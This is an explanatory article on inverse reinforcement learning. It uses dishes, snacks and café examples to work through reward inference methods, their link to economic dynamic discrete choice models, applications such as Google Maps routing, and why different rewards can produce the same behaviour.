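# Inferring preferences from behaviour, and whether they carry over to other agents

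## The inverse problem and the two questions it raises

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The record lists the situations the agent met and the choices it made. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, for how good it is for the agent. Machine learning researchers have studied the problem under this name since the late 1990s, and economists have studied a close relative of it for longer. Both groups usually want to use the reward function somewhere else, for instance to predict how people will respond to a new tax or to train a robot. This raises two questions. Does behaviour contain enough information to determine the reward function? If it does, is that reward function still right in another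 setting, or for another agent?

### From reward to behaviour and back

According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), most IRL methods describe the agent with a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice made up of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A sink full of dirty dishes can illustrate all five.

The state is the situation at a given moment, such as whether the sink is full or empty this evening. The actions are what the agent can do, which here means washing up or leaving the dishes. The dynamics describe how each action changes the environment. If nobody dirties another plate, washing up leaves the sink empty tomorrow, and leaving the dishes keeps it full. Real dynamics also involve chance, so the model gives a probability to each possible next state. The reward function might give −3 to an evening of washing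 up, −1 to an evening of leaving a full sink alone, and 0 to an evening with an empty sink. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts for 9 today.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. The value of a policy is the discounted total of the rewards that the agent can expect from following it:

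V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Leaving the dishes forever has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, or −10. Washing up tonight has a value of −3, since every later evening brings 0. Putting it off until tomorrow has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−3), or −3.7, so the best policy is to wash up tonight.

This calculation solves the forward problem of deriving behaviour from a reward. Reinforcement learning methods do the same by trial and error, in problems far too large to solve by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on teaching machines what people want, describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping. In the inverse problem, the observer has everything in the Markov decision process except the reward, plus some recorded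 sequences of states and actions (called trajectories), and looks for the reward function that best explains them.

The inverse direction is harder because different explanations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the observer finds the dishes still in the sink every evening for a month. Perhaps this person hates washing up. If an evening of washing up has a reward of −12 instead of −3, then leaving the dishes, which has a value of −10, is the better policy. Or perhaps the person minds washing up no more than anyone else but cares very little about next week. At γ = 0.5, leaving the dishes forever has a value of only −2, which beats −3.

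### What Russell and Ng wanted it for

Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, which includes the agent's body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Because the body is treated as part of the environment, the reward is in principle separate from the body, and one can ask how an agent with a different body would act under the same reward.

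The first algorithms came two years later, in Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The paper described the full set of reward functions that would make a given policy the best one, and gave three methods for choosing among them: two for an observer who knows the whole policy, and a more realistic one for an observer who has only a finite number of trajectories. The set turned out to be inconveniently large. It always includes the reward function that gives 0 to everything, since every policy does equally well under it. Ng and Russell got around this with the rule of thumb of picking a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

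They had two uses in mind, the first of which was scientific. Reinforcement learning looked promising as a model of how animals and people learn, but such a model needs a reward function, and nobody can observe an animal's reward function directly. The original examples included bees looking for flowers and songbirds learning to sing, and McGill University (2024) still uses both in its lecture slides on the subject. A bee may weigh nectar against the length of the flight, though a biologist could assume it cares only about nectar. The only evidence for how it weighs the two is where it flies.

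The other use was engineering. Chess has an obvious reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that play against themselves with that reward have become better than any human player. Most tasks have no obvious reward. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might give +1 to any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 to any action that does the opposite. But the car must also leave a safe gap in front and behind, so the designer adds a term for distance, finds that it interferes with the speed term, and starts adjusting them. Recordings of people merging already contain the balance that the designer is trying to find by hand.

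The engineering use has done well. In an early success, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger application in Google Maps, where Google's researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

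### Why not just copy the behaviour?

An engineer with good recordings of an expert could skip the reward and train a machine to do what the expert did in each state. This is imitation learning, and it needs no theory of what the expert wanted. Ng and Russell gave a reason to infer the reward anyway, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*: the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole and did not prove it.

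For example, suppose a person who washes up by hand every evening moves to a flat with a dishwasher. A machine that has copied the old policy will still wash up by hand. A machine that has the reward (a full sink is bad, and so is effort) can redo the forward calculation with the new dynamics and load the dishwasher. Arora and Doshi point out that even a much smaller change, such as a different amount of random noise in the dynamics, can make a copied policy useless, often with no simple way to repair it, while the reward needs at most extra values for new states.

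Copying is even harder when the copier is a different kind of agent. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that a software agent would never perform most of the actions that people perform in videos and books. Even when the task is nominally the same, as with a person driving in the 1930s and a self-driving car in 2016, it is difficult to turn the old policy into a useful new one.

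This is a good argument against copying policies, but a weaker one for trusting rewards. Arora and Doshi say that a learner can use the reward as it stands if it has the same environment and the same goals as the expert, but having the same goals is a strong assumption. If the goals differ, the reward represents the expert's preferences rather than the learner's, even if it carries over to every new environment.

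### Preference and choice in economics

Economists had been arguing about the step from choices to wants for sixty years before Russell's paper. In the classical theory, someone takes an apple over a pear because they prefer it, perhaps for the greater pleasure it brings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to turn this around. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to remove mental states from the theory by defining preference in terms of choice, so that preferring the apple just means choosing it when the pear is also on offer. Economists who take this approach, known as the theory of revealed preference, can still ask whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, but *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* notes that they do so "without any reference to any underlying motivation". The idea was very influential, but most economists did not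 go so far as to define preference as choice, and Samuelson may have had second thoughts too.

The best-known objection to reading preferences directly from choices is in Sen (1973), *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Suppose police question two prisoners separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. If both keep quiet because they follow a code against informing, someone who reads preferences directly from choices must conclude that each prefers the longer sentence. It is far more natural to say that each would like the shorter sentence but follows the code anyway. Sen later called this kind of motive commitment. If people often act on commitment, even a perfect record of their choices can give a false picture of what they want for themselves.

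Choice also depends on belief, a point that Hausman (2012) did most to press in *Revealed-Preference Theory*. Steinhardt and Evans show how IRL can go wrong when it misjudges what a person believes. In their example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that the person knew the opening hours, the best explanation is that they like walking. Belief can also explain the unwashed dishes. A person with the original reward of −3 for washing up, and with γ = 0.9, will leave the dishes in the sink if they feel certain that a flatmate will do them tomorrow, because the expected total reward for leaving them is then −1. This is a third explanation for the full sink, and in this one the reward and the discount factor are the same as those of the person who washes up at once.

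Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would fail to reveal people's preferences even to an observer who knew their beliefs. The same seems true of Sen's prisoners, who could know everything about their situation and still keep quiet.

IRL uses the same kind of data as Samuelson, but treats choices as evidence of a hidden reward that causes them, rather than as the definition of preference. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe IRL as extending revealed preference from single decisions, the typical subject of work on eliciting preferences, to long sequences of decisions, where an early action may make sense only because of what it allows later. They also stress that the observer must assume some link from reward to behaviour before inferring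 anything. Under all the usual assumptions, the agent does what is best for it, give or take some noise. The objections from commitment and belief, which threatened the meaning of the word "preference" in Samuelson's account, are therefore sources of error in IRL, because an observer who assumes the wrong link will infer the wrong reward.

Economists who study sequences of choices separately developed much the same approach. Their field, dynamic discrete choice, also models people with Markov decision processes and tries to recover the reward. Rawat and Rust show that its standard equations are nearly the same as those of a leading family of IRL methods. The two fields differ mostly in purpose. Economists want to predict what people will do after a policy change and whether they will be better off, while engineers want a reward to train a machine with.

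### Inferring a reward and carrying it over

An inferred reward can be wrong and still predict behaviour perfectly, as long as nothing changes. The person who hates washing up and the person who ignores next week both leave the dishes every night, so an observer who confuses the two will not notice the mistake. Suppose a cleaner then offers to empty the sink for a fee that has a reward of −5. The person who hates washing up accepts, because −5 is better than −10, while the impatient person declines, because −5 is worse than −2. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would therefore predict the wrong response to the offer. Even a correctly inferred reward may not carry over to other people, since an observer who knows one person's reward completely may still know very little about the next person's.

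What counts as carrying over depends on what changes. In the simplest case, the agent stays the same and the dynamics change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same drivers would do under other rates. The economists found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These predictions all assume that drivers' preferences stay the same when the tax changes.

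The body can change too. A reward learned from a creature with four working legs may have to guide one with only two. Both creatures have the same goal by design, but the second must find its own way of moving towards it.

Applying a reward inferred from one person to another is a larger step, although it is so common that it is easy to miss. When engineers use recorded merges to learn the speed and safety preferences of "a typical driver", they assume that what they learned from some drivers holds for the driver now on the ramp. That assumption is probably safe for merging, because drivers don't want to crash.

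Finally, a machine may act on a person's behalf. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. If the human likes coffee in the morning, the robot should make coffee for the human to drink, without acquiring a taste for coffee itself.

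Ana and Ben work in the same office, where there is usually a bowl of peanuts on the table. Ana enjoys eating them, but Ben is allergic, so they would be bad for him. An observer has watched Ana for a month, has never seen Ben eat anything, and now has to choose a snack for each of them.

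## How a reward is estimated from choices

The observer watched Ana choose one snack on each of 22 working days. She chose peanuts on 16 days (73 per cent) and an apple on 6. An IRL method has to turn a record like this into numbers for how much she values each snack, and the main methods differ mostly in how they explain the days she chose an apple.

### Margins and feature counts

The oldest method is the margin method, a rule of thumb from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Its inputs are the agent's whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. In each state, the algorithm measures the gap in value between the action the agent takes and the next-best one, and it looks for the reward function that makes the total gap largest.

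In the dishes example, the gap between washing up tonight (−3) and putting it off until tomorrow (−3.7) was 0.7. Doubling every reward would double the gap, so the search would never end without a cap on the size of the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) include both this cap and a penalty on large rewards. According to The Gradient, the penalty favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. The method outputs a single reward function, chosen partly because it is simple.

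This method fails on Ana's record, because no reward function makes peanuts both better and worse than an apple. At most, an observer using it could conclude that she likes them equally. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised this as a general problem for margin methods. People often behave imperfectly, and the observer's model often leaves out something they care about. In either case, there may be no reward function that makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

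In 2004 Abbeel and Ng took on an easier problem in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm takes in the dynamics, recorded trajectories and a list of features, and they assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. The observer adds up each feature along every recorded trip, discounting later steps, and averages the totals over the trips to get the expert's feature counts.

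Suppose the driver averages 5 miles of motorway and 2 left turns per trip, and a machine's trips have the same averages. Then the driver and the machine earn the same total reward, however much the driver dislikes left turns. A machine that matches the expert's feature counts therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody learns what those standards are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as much as possible. It solves the forward problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its list, and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead. The output is a policy, or a mixture of several, that performs about as well as the expert. The algorithm also produces weights, but Abbeel and Ng did not guarantee that these are the expert's true ones. The lack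 of a guarantee hardly matters to an engineer who wants a good driver, but it matters a lot to an observer who wants to know what Ana likes.

### Softmax choice

To make sense of the apples, the observer needs a model in which people usually, but not always, take the better action. The standard one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, and the sum runs over every available action b. The person almost always takes the best action when the noise scale σ is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large.

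Nothing follows from a single snack, so Q is just the reward. Dividing Ana's probability of taking peanuts by her probability of taking an apple cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

r(peanuts) − r(apple) = σ × ln(0.73/0.27)

The logarithm is 0.99, so peanuts are about 1 better for Ana than an apple if the noise scale is 1, and about 2 better if it is 2. We can't tell from her choices which is right, because someone with a mild preference who chooses carefully and someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can both pick peanuts 73 per cent of the time. We can also estimate only the difference between the two rewards, so 101 and 100 fit her choices as well as 1 and 0.

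*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for using exponentials. If the observer assumes only that a person's choices are, on average, within a certain distance of the best one, then softmax is the distribution that adds the least to that assumption. A larger distance means a larger σ.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir built this formula into Bayesian IRL in 2007. Their method takes the trajectories, the dynamics and a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward function before any behaviour is observed. It computes how probable the recorded choices would be under each reward function and updates the prior accordingly.

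For example, suppose the observer first thinks that the difference in reward between peanuts and an apple is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and takes σ to be 1. Sixteen choices of peanuts and six of an apple are about ten times as probable if the difference is 1 as if it is 0, and almost seven times as probable as if it is 2. The update gives the three differences probabilities of 8, 80 and 12 per cent. The output is this whole distribution, so the observer can see how much doubt remains. Realistic problems have far too many reward functions to list, so the algorithm draws a random sample of them instead.

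Rawat and Rust point out that when Bayesian IRL calculates Q, it assumes that the person will act perfectly from the next step onwards, even though the same model has them choosing imperfectly now. Ziebart and colleagues found another problem. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. A driver who follows the Bayesian IRL rule is equally likely to take either road at A, so they take the first route 50 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The percentages change on the way back, even though the driver's preferences are the same. An observer who fits a reward with this rule could therefore mistake the effect of where the roads split for a preference.

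### Maximum entropy and one full iteration

Ziebart and colleagues solved this by going back to feature counts. Many distributions over routes have the same feature counts as the recorded trips. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. It favours one route over another only as far as the feature counts require. This distribution is again a softmax, but over whole routes, so the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The three equally good routes now each have a probability of one third.

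That version works well on roads, where a left turn reliably takes the driver left. In environments with more chance, Rawat and Rust explain, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes luck as well as choice, and this biases the model towards taking risks. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues published a corrected version, maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It rests on the soft Bellman equation, here in two parts:

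V(s) = σ × ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q available in state s. In the soft version, it is slightly larger. If Q is 1 for peanuts and 0 for an apple, and the noise σ is 1, then V is ln(e + 1), or 1.31, and it falls towards 1 as σ shrinks. The agent then picks actions by softmax over these Q values.

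The inputs are the same as Abbeel and Ng's. The algorithm looks for the feature weights that make the recorded choices most probable, and it improves them step by step by following the gradient, which says how much to raise or lower each weight. With σ at 1, the gradient is remarkably simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − predicted feature counts

If people make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the reward for left turns. When the gradient reaches zero, the predicted and observed counts match, so the most probable weights also satisfy the maximum entropy condition.

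To illustrate a full iteration, suppose someone comes home every Saturday to a full sink and, according to the records, washes up on 60 per cent of weekends, on either Saturday or Sunday. The observer sets the reward for leaving a full sink at −1 and the noise scale at 1, ignores discounting because the time is so short, and starts by guessing a reward of −3 for washing up.

The backward pass begins with the last decision. On Sunday, washing up has a value of −3 and leaving the dishes has a value of −1, so there is a 12 per cent chance that this person would wash up. The soft value of a full sink on Sunday is ln(e⁻³ + e⁻¹), or −0.87. Leaving the dishes on Saturday therefore has a value of −1.87, which is −1 for Saturday plus −0.87 for the full sink on Sunday. Washing up on Saturday has a value of −3, because an empty sink on Sunday has a value of 0. The probability of washing up on Saturday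 is 24 per cent.

The forward pass applies these probabilities in order, starting with Saturday. The person washes up on Saturday in 24 per cent of weekends. They wash up on Sunday in 12 per cent of the remaining weekends, which is about 9 per cent of all weekends. The predicted count is therefore about 0.33 per weekend.

In the last step, the algorithm subtracts the predicted count of 0.33 from the observed count of 0.60 and adds the difference, 0.27, to the reward for washing up, raising it from −3 to −2.73. (It could also take a larger or smaller step in the same direction.) It then starts again. In the second iteration, the predicted count is 0.40. After many more, the reward settles at about −1.9, where the predicted count is 0.60. The algorithm outputs this reward and a policy that reproduces the observed count.

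With more features, the algorithm does one subtraction for each. The backward pass takes the most computation because the algorithm must solve the forward problem again every time it changes the weights. Later methods, such as adversarial IRL, replace the weighted sum with a neural network and use sampled trajectories to avoid most of this computation.

### The same equations in economics

John Rust had arrived at the same equations in 1987 from a different starting point. Economists already had Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices. In his model, each snack has an extra reward for Ana each day that she can feel but the observer cannot see. For example, the apple may appeal to her more than usual after a salty breakfast. She always takes the snack with the higher total reward, so she never chooses at random.

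Ana therefore takes the apple whenever its extra reward exceeds that of the peanuts by more than the usual difference between the two snacks' rewards. To calculate how often this happens, the economist needs a distribution for the extra rewards. Rust used the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If each extra reward is an independent draw from this distribution with scale σ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability of each choice. If the extra rewards also average zero, the average total reward for the snack Ana picks is σ × ln Σ exp(Q/σ), the soft value from the last section's equation. Using that as the value of tomorrow's choice gives the soft Bellman equation.

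Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for any finite number of actions and concludes that no one can tell the two models apart from a record of states and actions, however long. The equivalence depends on the Gumbel distribution, which economists use largely because it makes the sums easy. Rawat and Rust note that other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, give no such formula. The standard model also assumes that each day's extra rewards are unrelated to the previous day's, which would be wrong if Ana stopped liking peanuts for a week at a time.

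The two fields use the same equations but interpret the randomness differently. Economists attribute it to tastes that the observer cannot see. In maximum entropy IRL, the agent's objective includes a bonus for entropy, as if people preferred a mixed policy to always taking the same action. Rawat and Rust find this hard to justify because it is not clear why anyone should care how mixed their policy is. They mention one possible answer, that the entropy term represents the effort of finding out about the options, but the work that proposed it covers only single choices. Bayesian IRL instead treats departures from the best action as mistakes.

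The difference matters when someone acts on the estimate. Suppose that peanuts are worth 1 more than an apple to Ana, that σ is 1, and that the office manager is deciding whether to give her peanuts every day or let her choose. If she takes apples on days when she really wants one, choosing is worth 1.31 a day to her on average, compared with 1 for daily peanuts. If the apples are mistakes, choosing is worth only 0.73, and she would be better off with peanuts every day. The same record and estimated reward support opposite decisions, so the manager would have to ask Ana, or find out some other way, whether she wanted the apples she took.

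### Pushes, off switches and unbroken vases

People reveal preferences by pushing a robot's arm aside, telling it off or switching it off, as well as by doing a task while someone records them. Jeon and colleagues showed that softmax choice can model many of these behaviours if the observer specifies which options the person had and what each would have made the robot do.

If a person presses the robot's off switch, the robot stops and stays where it is, and if they leave the switch alone, the robot finishes what it was doing. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that standing still has a higher reward than carrying on, and the robot can use that evidence the next time it is about to do the same thing. When the person pushes the robot's arm instead, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Each push corresponds to the robot's planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through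 the place where that push would leave the arm.

Instructions work the same way. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can work this out only if it considers what else the person might have said.

If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the observer can multiply their probabilities, so a demonstration and a later push both count towards the same estimate. In simulated experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of evidence early on, when the robot knew little, and that asking people to compare two trajectories became better later. They also suggest that the kind of feedback a person gives is itself evidence, since someone who reaches for the off switch has chosen not to give the robot's arm a gentle push.

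The estimate can be wrong if the list of options is wrong, and the observer usually has to guess that list. Suppose the apples had run out on 6 of the days when Ana took peanuts. Her choices on those days are not evidence of which snack she prefers, and the remaining 10 days of peanuts and 6 of apples give a difference of only 0.51, about half the original estimate.

An observer can learn something about a person's preferences from the state of a room the person has left. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room to reach a purple door. Nobody has told it to be careful of the vase in the middle. But someone has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if they didn't care about it.

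Their algorithm takes in a single state of the room, the dynamics, a list of features, and where the person started (or a guess at it). It computes the maximum causal entropy gradient for every past that could have led to that state, then averages the gradients, giving more weight to the more probable pasts. In small simulated rooms, a robot using the inferred reward walked around the vase. When it saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty, it inferred that the person wanted apples in the basket and went on picking them. When it saw that one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running, it inferred that the person wanted the train to run, and put in the other battery when the first ran out. It also inferred that the person disliked having spare batteries, because the evidence fit both explanations almost equally well.

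The idea failed in one room, where the vase stood well away from any route the person would have taken. The robot could not infer from the intact vase whether the person cared about it, and walked straight through it. The same problem arises in inferring Ben's allergy. If he never goes near the peanuts, the bowl will look the same at the end of the day whether peanuts would make him ill or he just finds them boring.

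### Taxis and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on the movements of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the area as a network of over 300,000 road segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned the feature weights from a fifth of the usable trips. For each of the remaining 7,403 trips, they gave the model the start and destination and compared its most probable route with the one the driver took.

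On average, the predicted route matched 79 per cent of the distance the driver travelled. Rawat and Rust report this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, which overstates the result. The model matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips. A rule that picked the fastest route, based on the speed of each road, matched 72 per cent of the distance on average, and at least 90 per cent on 43 per cent of trips. The learned reward was clearly better, but most of its accuracy came from taxi drivers' preference for fast routes.

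Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same ideas to the world's roads and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) defines this improvement as the relative increase in the share of trips where the suggested route exactly matches the one people took. It was 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for scooters and other two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 43 to 50 per cent of trips.

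Google's algorithm uses softmax choice for a set number of steps at the start of a route and assumes the best route after that. Changing this number turns it into most of the methods in this section. With zero softmax steps it is a margin method, with one it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit it is maximum entropy IRL. Ten steps worked best. The researchers suspect that this is closer to how people plan, weighing many possibilities for the next few turns and considering the rest only roughly.

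But the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. In the nine cities where the researchers compared them, the best versions of Google's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL matched 50.3 and 50.1 per cent of driving trips, respectively. The number of parameters mattered much more. With a simple weighted sum of features, Google's algorithm matched 45.5 per cent. Giving every road segment its own adjustable reward, which accounts for nearly all of the 360 million parameters, raised this to 49.3 per cent.

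Some of those 360 million numbers are clearly not preferences. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, so drivers kept using the road, and the algorithm assigned that segment a large positive reward. This reward corrected a mistake in the map, which is useful for giving directions but would be misleading as a description of what drivers want. The researchers acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect people's true preferences.

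There are other reasons for caution. Google collected the trips from people who had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested. The regional models also did worse outside their own regions. The researchers take this as a sign of local preferences, though local map errors could presumably contribute too.

Success at predicting routes is therefore good evidence that a reward function will keep predicting them well on similar roads and for similar people. It is much weaker evidence that the reward function is true, as in the example of the unwashed dishes. In Rawat and Rust's extreme example, an observer reproduces people's behaviour perfectly just by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often people choose it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) draw the same distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how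 people travel. Researchers can test prediction on trips held back from training. To test whether a method has recovered people's preferences, they need either artificial data, where they know the true reward, or a real change in conditions, such as a new toll. Tran and colleagues found that studies of real changes are still scarce in transport.

Economists have run a few such tests elsewhere, using field experiments in which some people get a new policy and others carry on as before. Rawat and Rust cite two cases, from 2006 and 2026, in which researchers estimated a reward only from the people who carried on as before, then accurately predicted how the new policy changed the others' behaviour. A reward that merely fitted the old behaviour would probably have predicted the change poorly.

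## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

An observer with unlimited data can still be unable to tell which reward function is the right one. Suppose they know exactly how often an agent takes each action in each state, as well as the dynamics, the discount factor and the rule that turns the agent's rewards into choices. (If they don't know that rule, the ambiguity is worse.) Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, use a counting argument to show how much information is missing. If the agent has 3 actions in each of 100 states, there are 300 rewards to find. The 3 action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observed behaviour supplies only 200 independent numbers, which is one too few for each state.

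Many reward functions therefore fit the recorded behaviour perfectly. Some would work as well as the true one for any purpose, while others give wrong predictions as soon as something changes.

### Constants, scale and places the agent never goes

Suppose Ana is on the street. She can drink tea from a stall right away for a reward of 5, or walk to a café for a reward of 0 and then drink coffee there for a reward of 10. Either drink ends the outing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 5 from tea, so she walks.

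Adding a constant to every reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. In the dishes example, an extra 1 every evening forever adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to the value of every policy. But the best policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if the agent receives the constant for the same number of steps whatever it does, and Ana's outing is longer if she walks. Subtracting 5 from all three of her rewards would reduce the value of tea to 0 and of walking to −5 + 0.9 × 5, or −0.5, so she would have tea instead.

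Behaviour also leaves the scale of rewards ambiguous. If Ana always takes the best action, doubling every reward doesn't change her choices, because 18 is more than 10 just as 9 is more than 5. If she follows softmax choice, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the noise scale σ, which is why we could not tell from her snack record how strong her preference was. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual practice of setting σ to 1, so rewards are in units of noise.

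An observer also learns little about places the agent never goes. If Ana always takes the best action, she never has tea. Even an observer who knew the other two rewards could conclude only that the reward for tea is below 9, so it might be 8.9 or −1,000. If she follows softmax choice with σ at 1, she has tea on about 1.8 per cent of Saturdays, and the observer can infer from that frequency that tea is exactly 4 worse than walking. The observer would then lack information only about places she could not reach.

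In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Perfect behaviour leaves more about the reward undetermined than softmax behaviour does, because under softmax choice the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is. An observer can use this information only if the person's mistakes follow the softmax formula, which is a strong assumption for an action someone takes once or twice a year.

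### Potential shaping

The ambiguity that causes most trouble is potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. To shape a reward function, choose any number h(s) for each state s (its potential) and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and E[h(s′)] is the average of its potential, weighted by how likely each next state is.

Behaviour stays the same because the extra terms cancel along a trajectory, except for one that depends only on the starting state. Suppose the trajectory starts in state s₀ and goes on to s₁ and s₂. The first step adds γh(s₁) − h(s₀). The second adds γh(s₂) − h(s₁), which is multiplied by γ because it comes a step later, so it contributes γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁). The two terms in h(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. The last term shrinks to 0 as the trajectory goes on, or is 0 if the trajectory ends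 in a state with a potential of 0, leaving only −h(s₀). The agent cannot change where it starts, so the total reward changes by the same amount under every policy, and the best policy does not change.

Kang gives a proof for softmax choice. Let Q and V be the values that solve the soft Bellman equation for the original reward, and guess that the new ones are Q(s, a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s). The two guesses agree with each other, since taking the same number off every Q in a state takes that number off its soft value too. Putting them into the equation for the shaped reward gives

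r′(s, a) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − h(s) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The guess is therefore the equation's only solution. In this solution, the value of every action in state s is lower by the same amount, h(s). Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between action values, so they do not change.

In Ana's case, let the café have a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0. The walk now has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. Coffee has a reward of 10 + 0 − 10, or 0, and tea still has a reward of 5. Going to the café has a value of 9 under both reward functions, so Ana goes either way. The shaped reward describes someone who loves the walk and gets nothing from the coffee, and no record of what Ana does on Saturdays could rule out that she is such a person.

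Now suppose the café is shut, so Ana would get nothing to drink there. Under the true reward, walking is worth 0, so she has tea. Under the shaped reward, walking is still worth 9, so an observer who uses it will predict that she sets off for the café anyway. A robot built to help her might use the same reward and take her there.

### The log-policy estimate

Potential shaping also accounts for everything else that softmax behaviour leaves open, once the observer knows the noise scale and the agent can reach every state. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Softmax choice implies that σ × ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Replacing Q with r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

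r(s, a) = σ × ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The record determines the first term on the right but not V. The observer can choose any value for each state, and the formula will give a reward function that fits the record perfectly. Different choices give reward functions that differ by potential shaping. Economists proved a version of this in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that produces a given softmax policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which each choice of values corresponds to exactly one reward function.

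The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere. The estimated reward is then σ × ln π(a|s), the trivial estimate that Rawat and Rust warned about. It fits any softmax behaviour perfectly, because exponentiating the logarithm of a probability gives back the probability.

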